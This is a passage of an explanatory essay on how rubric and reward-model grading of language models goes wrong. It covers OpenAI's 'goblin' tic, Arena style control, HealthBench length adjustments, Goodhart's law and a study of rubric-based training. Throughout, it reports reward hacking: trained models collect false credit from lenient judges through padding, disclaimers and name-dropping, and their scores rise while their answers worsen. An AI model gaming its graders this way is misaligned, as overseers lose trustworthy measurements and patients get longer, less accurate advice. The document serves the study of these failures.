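A preference in the grading can be so specific that nobody thinks to look for it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked it to check those words too. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that the company wasn't alarmed.

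The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they appeared more often under "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

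The instructions could explain some of this, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. To see whether training also played a part, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it was higher on average for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but even a small advantage can matter in training if it is consistent.

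OpenAI wanted playfulness, and the creatures were an unintended way to score well on it. The company doesn't explain how it computed the reward, so the fault may have been in a written criterion, a judge or some other scoring model.

The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

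1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a particular tic, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating text.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

A model can pick up the habit from supervised fine-tuning data, even without the original reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

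OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

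The account is persuasive, though OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The evidence for the spread is the parallel rise during training and the contaminated data. GPT-5.5 is the most useful example for anyone repairing a rubric, because it shows that deleting a faulty reward doesn't clean up the text that earlier models wrote under its influence.

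### Separating style from substance

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a strength, written β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

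If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so if voters like long answers, a long-winded model gets a higher strength.

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the site, published a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style features to the formula:

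P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is how much that difference sways voters. The length difference is relative to the total length:

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Twenty extra words therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 words, where z₁ is 0.33 in size, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520 words, where it is 0.02. (Arena actually counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.)

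The calculation estimates strengths and style effects together. It can separate them because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If models win more often when their answer is longer, γ₁ rises, and the calculation can attribute those wins to length instead of strength. For example, if models A and B are equally strong, γ₁ is 1, and A's answer is three times as long as B's, then z₁ is 0.5 and A wins 62% of the time. Without the length term, the ranking would count that advantage as strength.

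Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Dubois and colleagues had made a similar correction for length earlier in 2024, in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the winners. Arena's *FAQ* still mentions style control as part of its method, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, markdown and loading time.

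Style control can also remove too much. Li and colleagues point out that working through a hard problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The calculation has no measure of correctness, so it may attribute part of that improvement to length and underrate a model that shows its work. The effects of style also vary with the task. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that the search ranking would return to the plain formula by default, because style affected votes differently there.

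### Adjusting a rubric score for length

HealthBench scores need a different correction because they don't come from votes. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity, measured how the score changed with length, and subtracted the average effect. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, give the formula as

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the raw score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c is the penalty per character. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses marks and a shorter one gains them.

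The length adjustment can change which model looks better. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw score of 50.8 and its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, had 47.9. GPT-5.3's answers were about 500 characters shorter, and after the adjustment both models scored 49.6.

The change was larger for KMed-31B, the medical model that Heo and colleagues trained. On HealthBench Hard, its raw score of 41.9 beat GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.6 and Claude Opus 5's 38.3. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 and Claude Opus 5 32.0. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhao and colleagues found much smaller effects when they similarly adjusted the scores of their ten models. The models' ranking stayed the same on laboratory reports and changed only slightly on the simpler scenarios.

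A fixed penalty per character deducts as much for a vital warning as for padding of the same length. It also makes no sense for answers much shorter or longer than usual. On HealthBench Hard, the penalty per character, c, is 0.0000784, so an empty answer with a raw score of zero would gain 15.7 points out of 100, a little less than the 17.8 that GPT-5.3 Instant scored before the adjustment.

Developers can also tune a system to raise its adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system made of several AI agents, reports that the developers studied how answer length affected their results on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. They then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose slightly, from 0.617 to 0.627. If the 1,600 or so characters removed were padding, the penalty worked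 as intended. But the score alone doesn't show whether the system also dropped some useful advice that no criterion covered.

### When is a feature optional?

One objection to all these corrections is that style can be part of quality. A slide deck needs headings, and medical advice for the public needs plain language. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that physicians wrote criteria for avoiding technical jargon, among other things. Rudeness can also be appropriate. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends style control to emojis and tone, found that very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users had written prompts like "Roast me".

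To test whether a feature is optional, a rubric's author can remove it from a good answer and leave everything else the same. The feature is optional if the prompt didn't ask for it and the user could do what they wanted just as well with the edited answer. As with the docstring, the result depends on who the user is and what they will do with the answer. Soumik's comparison of markdown and plain prose is a small version of this test with real readers, and suggests that markdown was mostly optional for those questions.

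If a patient asks what a high creatinine result means, one answer might explain that creatinine is a waste product and that the kidneys may not be filtering it well. Another might give the same facts in terms of "reduced glomerular filtration". The patient may not understand the second answer, so plain language is necessary here and deserves marks. If a kidney specialist asked the same question, either answer would do, and a criterion for plain language would give false credit. A heading above a three-sentence explanation would be optional for both the patient and the specialist.

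Med Evidence Bench's criteria on sources are harder to judge. The prompts don't ask for sources, so the question is whether a clinician could use a correct interpretation equally well without one. A clinician probably could for a routine result, but may want to check the guideline before starting a risky treatment. Zhao and colleagues' defence is good in that case, but weaker when a criterion accepts only a Chinese guideline. They acknowledge that answers relying on equivalent international guidance may have missed out on credit, although a hospital in China could have good reasons to follow the local version. Adding "name the guideline you relied on" to the prompts would solve most of the problem. The criteria would then test whether a model can find the right evidence, instead of partly testing whether it volunteers a citation.

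## Why does selecting for a high score make a decent rubric worse?

Selecting for a high score causes a problem even when neither the rubric nor the judge is biased. The answer with the highest score is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. This is separate from the problem of a criterion that requires a named source, or a judge that favors markdown, which gives wrong marks from the first answer it grades.

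### The best of 100 answers

Suppose every answer has a true quality, and its score is that quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Let quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let them also be independent, so that good and bad answers are equally likely to get too many marks. If an answer scores 2, how good is it? Quality and error have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to be the larger part of the total. On average each contributes half, and the expected quality is 1. For any score s,

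E(quality | score = s) = s/2

The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The score is the sum of two independent standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, and the best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.55. On average, half of that, about 1.77, is quality and the other half is error. Selection still helps a lot, since an answer picked at random has an expected quality of 0, but a perfect grader would pick one with an expected quality of 2.51.

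When quality and error vary by different amounts, the score's reliability, λ, replaces the one half in the formula. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement of the best of N answers as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the error and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For 100 answers, the formula gives the following.

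| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a formula of this kind on real data. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, picked the best rewrite in each batch of four using a small set of questions, and scored it again on other questions. When they used 16 questions for picking, the winner's real lead over its batch was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. The formula predicted that share with an average error of 6 percentage points. The scoring errors in their study came from using few questions, not from a rubric, but the arithmetic is the same.

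The score also ranks the selected answers less reliably than it ranks all answers. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all answers, 0.38 among the top tenth and 0.30 among the top hundredth. The top scores are close together, while their errors still vary about as much as they did before selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because expected quality keeps rising even as the correlation shrinks towards zero.

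### How quality can fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the best-known picture of Goodhart's law in language models. Gao and colleagues measured quality with a large reward model (a model trained to score answers) in place of human raters, and selected answers with smaller models trained to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for the smaller models' scores, the large model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell. They point out that ordinary noise like that in the example above can't cause the fall, because with such noise expected quality always rises with the score.

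Rare, large scoring errors can make the selected answer worse as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a judge measures quality exactly, except that it gives one answer in 1,000 an undeserved 10 points. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an expected quality of 1.52, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. But among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the bonus. An answer with the bonus then gets the top score, so the expected quality drops to 1.37. With 10,000 answers, it rises only to 1.50.

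A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is heavy-tailed, quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, and the two are independent, then demanding ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from excellent work. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit as the required score rises.

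The second result assumes that a grader's errors are independent of answer quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is untrue of real graders. In one of their examples, the grader is accurate on very good and very bad answers but erratic on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers, even though the errors are normally distributed. The outcome can be even worse if the largest errors occur mainly on bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which selecting for the score drives quality to its minimum.

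Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed on answers written by a language model. A rubric score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it stops at 1. But that ceiling creates another problem, because answers tie at the top. If one answer in 1,000 deserves full marks and three in 1,000 get them by fooling the judge, three quarters of the full-mark answers don't deserve their score, and drawing more answers doesn't change that share.

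Quality can also fall without any grading mistakes, if the feature that earns marks does harm in large amounts. For example, a medical rubric might give one point per relevant warning, where the first few warnings help the patient but a long list hides the important ones. If w warnings give a quality of w − w²/8, four warnings are best and eight are no better than none. The rubric then ranks answers correctly up to four warnings, but in reverse order of quality beyond that.

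### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these effects by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

The best-of-100 calculation is an example of regressional Goodhart, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in building AI agents, describes it as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a score. In the example, the developer halves every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change which answer ranks first. Discounting changes the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a score of 3.0 with a reliability of 0.5 predicts a quality of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with a reliability of 0.8 predicts 2.0.

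The medical warnings are an example of extremal Goodhart, where selection pushes answers outside the range in which the measure worked. An author who tested the rubric only on answers with one to four warnings would have found nothing wrong. The relationship between score and quality can also change abruptly. If an app shows only the first 2,000 characters of an answer, extra detail may be useful up to that limit and then cause the conclusion to be cut off.

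In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measured feature directly, without changing whatever made it a good sign of quality. The docstring criterion fails this way once models are rewarded for docstrings, because adding a docstring doesn't make the code better tested.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Suppose a hospital says it will buy whichever model scores highest on a public rubric. A vendor could then have its model open each answer with a sentence that mentions every criterion. The rubric may have worked well on models whose makers had never seen it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

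Several of these can affect a single rubric at once. The vendor's trick adds a feature directly, as in the docstring case, and may also push the answers far outside the range where anyone tested the rubric.

### How easy points replace a hard one

A rubric score is a sum, so a point for one criterion can make up for a point lost on another. In the duplicate-removal rubric, the right output is worth three points out of ten, while a docstring and the running time under a heading are together worth four. Suppose a model's programs give the right output half the time and never include either extra. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would add 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points to the average score, while asking for both extras in the prompt could add as many as 4.

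*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about medical rubrics. If p is the probability of meeting a criterion and w is its weight, then

expected score = (sum of w × p over all criteria) / (sum of all the weights)

Each criterion has a fixed weight in the score, however hard it is to meet. If the weights are equal, a response gets as much credit for reminding a patient to drink water as for correctly deciding that the patient needs emergency care, although the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost none.

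Choosing among finished answers has the same weakness. If only one of eight programs for the duplicate-removal task is correct, and each program has an even chance of meeting each of the other three criteria, the correct program gets the top score without a tie only 48% of the time.

Drawing more programs solves the problem for this rubric, because a program with 10/10 must be correct and a large enough sample will contain one. With a long rubric, though, hardly any answer meets every criterion. Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is the emergency referral. The model includes the referral in 10% of its answers and meets each of the other criteria half the time, independently. The best-scoring of 100 answers meets about 21 criteria, compared with 14.6 for an average answer, but it includes the referral only about 22% of the time, so the patient would still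 usually get the wrong advice.

Real medical rubrics also give easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer with both edits could therefore score higher than the original.

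The gain from name-dropping depended on the subject. Naming an item earned 32% as much as adding real but unrequested substance in medicine, 13% as much in general dialogue, and nothing detectable in writing and science. The science criteria required steps such as deriving a threshold energy, which a mention can't satisfy. Easy points can therefore be avoided, but when a rubric adds up points, any easy ones can make up for missed hard ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness, and its method withholds the score from answers that fail an essential criterion. In training, Mahmoud and colleagues saw rubric-based judges prefer a trained model to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original.

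### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail*, a study from Scale AI and two universities, that grading errors matter most when they occur among the best answers.

Their theory concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger selection. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers by score make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and the bottom tenth make up less than 0.01%. Mistakes about the bottom tenth therefore hardly matter.

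If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with score u, the trained model's expected quality is

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

Quality here is an answer's rank among the original model's answers, where 0.5 is average and 1 is best. The table gives the formula's values for a perfect grader and for two graders that each reverse the order of half the answers.

| Strength of selection | Perfect ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
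|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 0.5) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Moderate (β = 0.2) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

If a grader reverses the ranking of the worst half of answers, the error soon stops mattering as selection gets stronger. If it reverses the best half, the quality of the selected answer rises and then falls, because the grader gives its top score to an average answer. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking only the top 10% correctly gives close to ideal results under moderate selection, even if the grader gets the rest wrong.

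The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires answers of equal quality to get equal scores, which excludes random noise, and it requires scores to be spread as evenly as the qualities, which excludes the ties that short rubrics constantly produce. Using ranks also hides how much better the best answers are. If the top tenth are nearly identical, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. The theorem shows how much harm errors at the top would do, but it doesn't show how common those errors are.

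Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics written by GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The rubrics picked the answer that a GPT-4.1 judge preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because ties counted as wrong. Many of the failures may have been pairs of good answers that got the same score.

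The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers, identify what distinguished them, and add or revise criteria to capture the difference. After four rounds with answers from various strong models, accuracy on the stronger pairs was 47.9%. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics and compared the results with Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. On medical questions, the model trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons, and the one trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4%. In longer runs, the win rate began to collapse after about 60 training steps with the original rubrics and about 160 with the refined ones.

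Refinement also improved accuracy on the weaker pairs, from 66.2% to 69.8%, so these gains alone don't show that accuracy on the strongest answers matters most. A better test compares rubrics refined once using a pair of very strong answers with rubrics refined once using a pair of merely good ones. The rubrics refined with the very strong pair were more accurate on strong answers (45.8% against 42.2%) and slightly less accurate on weak ones (66.7% against 67.9%). The model trained with them also won more medical comparisons (26.5% against 22.4%). This fits the theory, but the differences in accuracy are small, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences.

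What counts as a top answer also changes as the model improves. *CARE* (2026) extends the theory to rubrics that developers update during training. It concludes that making a rubric accurate for top answers once, before training starts, is not enough.

### When selection is harmless

Selection does little damage when errors are small compared with the differences in quality. In the best-of-100 example, an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the result by only 0.05 from the 2.51 that a perfect grader would achieve. Better measurement can help a lot, as Hu and Tang's loops show. When the loops used 16 questions to choose among rewrites over many rounds, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

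Some large errors are harmless too. If a lenient judge adds the same amount to every answer's score, the ranking doesn't change. The leniency matters only if the developer reports the score as a measure of quality or compares it with a fixed pass mark.

Weak selection also limits the damage. The judge that could be fooled by one answer in 1,000 was useful for choosing among 10 or 100 answers, and did harm only when choosing among 1,000. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a more abstract setting, where limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids disaster and still gives valuable results from a flawed objective.

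How much selection is too much depends on how much is known about quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far selection moves the model from its starting point. Once K passes about log M, selecting harder brings no further gain and risks making answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. For picking the best of n answers, K grows roughly as log n, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. A handwritten rubric has no M to put into the formula, so its author has to find the limit by checking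 the winners.

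## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

Rubric-based training selects answers repeatedly, over thousands of questions, whereas a developer who picks the best of 100 answers selects once. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what a model learns from this repeated selection. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which they trained on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and an otherwise identical run used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria.

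For each question, the model wrote 16 answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge scored them. The training procedure, called GRPO, then compared the answers with one another:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 15 answers score 0.40 and one scores 0.44 because it ends with a disclaimer that the rubric rewards. Its advantage is 3.9, the same as if it had scored 0.80 for being far better than the rest. When the answers to a question are otherwise alike, a small undeserved bonus therefore influences training as much as a large improvement in quality.

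### New credit that stronger judges reject

When the judge's scores rise during training, the answers may be getting better, or the judge may be making more mistakes in their favor. To separate the two, the team had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade answers to 300 test questions per subject, using the same rubrics, every 25 training steps. They then looked at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge marked as met at one check but not at the check before. The exploitation rate is the share of this credit that all three reference models reject:

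exploitation rate = (weight of new credit that all three reject) / (weight of all new credit)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points, and the three models all reject 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Model size made little difference. When the team repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

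These rates are far above GPT-4o-mini's ordinary error rate. On the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of criteria received credit from GPT-4o-mini but not from most of the reference models. But newly credited criteria are a selected sample, so the judge's mistakes are more common among them.

Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader still improved the model at first. The reference score, which counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps of the medical run. By step 450 it had slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's scores were still rising. A developer watching only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have had no reason to stop at step 250, though the team found a warning sign in the trained model's word probabilities.

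The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise either because the model is collecting more false credit or because it is running out of real improvements to make. Both probably happened here, since the reference score levelled off while the false credit grew. Some new credit is also due to chance, because the model writes a fresh answer at each check and may happen to meet a criterion it missed the time before.

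Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a credit counts as false only if all three checking models reject it. That holds only if the unanimous rejections are correct. The team tested this against about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, using macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where 100 is perfect). The three models' unanimous verdicts scored about 80, no better than each model alone. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the models checking it did, some of the 15% to 28% may be the checkers' mistakes. The contrast between the two training judges is more reliable.

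### Three ways to misjudge a criterion

The team collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 explain each in a sentence. The explanations fell into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates all three using invented answers and one criterion from the medical rubrics. The criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

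| Error | An answer that might wrongly get the mark | What is missing | Share of false credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." | The dilution | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as stated | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, even with enough iron." | The whole explanation, which the judge fills in | 34.6% |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | "Blood volume increases during pregnancy." | The comparison between plasma and red cells | 29.4% |

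GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Splitting criteria that combine several requirements would prevent many of these errors.

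The explanations are also biased, because the instructions told GPT-5.4 to say why the judge had failed, so it couldn't conclude that the three reference models were too strict. This matters most for implied content. The judge broke the rules by giving the mark to the second answer in the table, but that answer isn't necessarily bad. It may satisfy a patient who wants to know whether mild anaemia is normal.

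All three errors favor answers that mention many points over answers that explain a few. A judge that accepts half a claim, or just the right topic, scores a passing mention nearly as high as a full explanation, and a model can fit many more mentions than explanations into the limit of 2,000 tokens per answer.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A stricter judge removed much of the false credit, but it didn't make the answers better overall. The team compared the model trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model on 500 questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

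Without the rubric, the models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training, on questions like those used in training and on questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Change on medical test questions | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
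| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical test questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers covered more of the subject but got worse in every other respect.

The same thing happened to some degree in all four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by about 1.0 and 0.3. Better judging therefore helped a lot and nearly closed the gap in science, though the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons there.

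Judges working without the rubric still had instructions to count false claims, giving a 5 for factual correctness if there were one or two and a 3 if there were three or four. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Suppose one claim in ten is false. An answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 has three and gets a 3, although the model is equally reliable in both. Some of the fall in factual correctness could come from this scale, and the instructions may have lowered the overall ratings too. Counting errors is still a reasonable way to grade medical advice, because a patient can act on any of them.

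The drop on HealthBench was much smaller. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the milder results there consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding mistakes. Those rubrics can't explain the ratings in the table, because the model had learned from the other rubrics in both cases and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. Length is a more likely explanation, since answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the medical test questions.

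The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 out of 100, but its answers also grew by about 1,400 characters. At the rate implied by OpenAI's figures, 6.0 points per 1,000 characters, length alone would account for 8.3 of the 9.6 points gained. OpenAI measured that rate on its own models, so it may not fit a small Qwen model, and some of the extra text was surely useful. Even so, the higher score is weak evidence that the advice improved.

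### Why most of the marks reward adding something

The team had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria made up 8.6%. The last column of the table is each type's weight multiplied by its change, which shows how much that type added to the total score.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to the score |
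|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A set of items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Something left out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

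Safety disclaimers made up 8.4% of the rubric's weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the 13.5-point gain. These points are easy to earn because advice to see a doctor fits at the end of almost any medical answer.

Facts are harder to supply, and they accounted for the largest share of the gain, so the gain was not all padding. But the model couldn't see which facts the rubric listed. The untrained model's reference score was 0.75 when it was given the medical rubrics as instructions and 0.25 without them. Part of that difference arises because the rubrics state the facts themselves. But a model that has to guess the criteria can improve its chances by saying more, since a true statement that matches no criterion loses no marks.

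A false statement often doesn't lower an answer's score, because most errors match no specific criterion. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" can catch them, but it takes away the same mark whether the answer contains one error or several. Before training, the model met criteria of this type only about a third of the time, so most answers were already losing that mark.

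The correlations fit this account. Across stages of training, when answers to a question met more presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the model seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall.

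Presence criteria dominate partly because they are easier to write. An author can list the facts, warnings and headings that a good answer should have, but not every way an answer could be wrong, misleading or tedious. Many rubrics also start from a reference answer, which supplies facts to list but no mistakes to avoid. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model also favor presence criteria. They reserve "Essential" for critical facts and safety checks and "Important" for reasoning and completeness, and they suggest an "Optional" criterion about conciseness if brevity is valued. The team gives brevity a weight of 0.3 and a critical fact a weight of 1.0. The instructions include a category for common mistakes, but it also covers omissions.

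HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. The exact shares depend on how the criteria are worded. Mahmoud and colleagues count "uses clear, jargon-free language" as a presence criterion, though it requires leaving jargon out. Counting every style criterion as an absence criterion would still leave 78.9% of the weight in the training rubrics on presence.

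The team describes this evidence as correlational, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance made the answers worse. They didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the largest version in the study has 32 billion parameters. Other training runs fill some of these gaps.

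### Empty lists and planted biases

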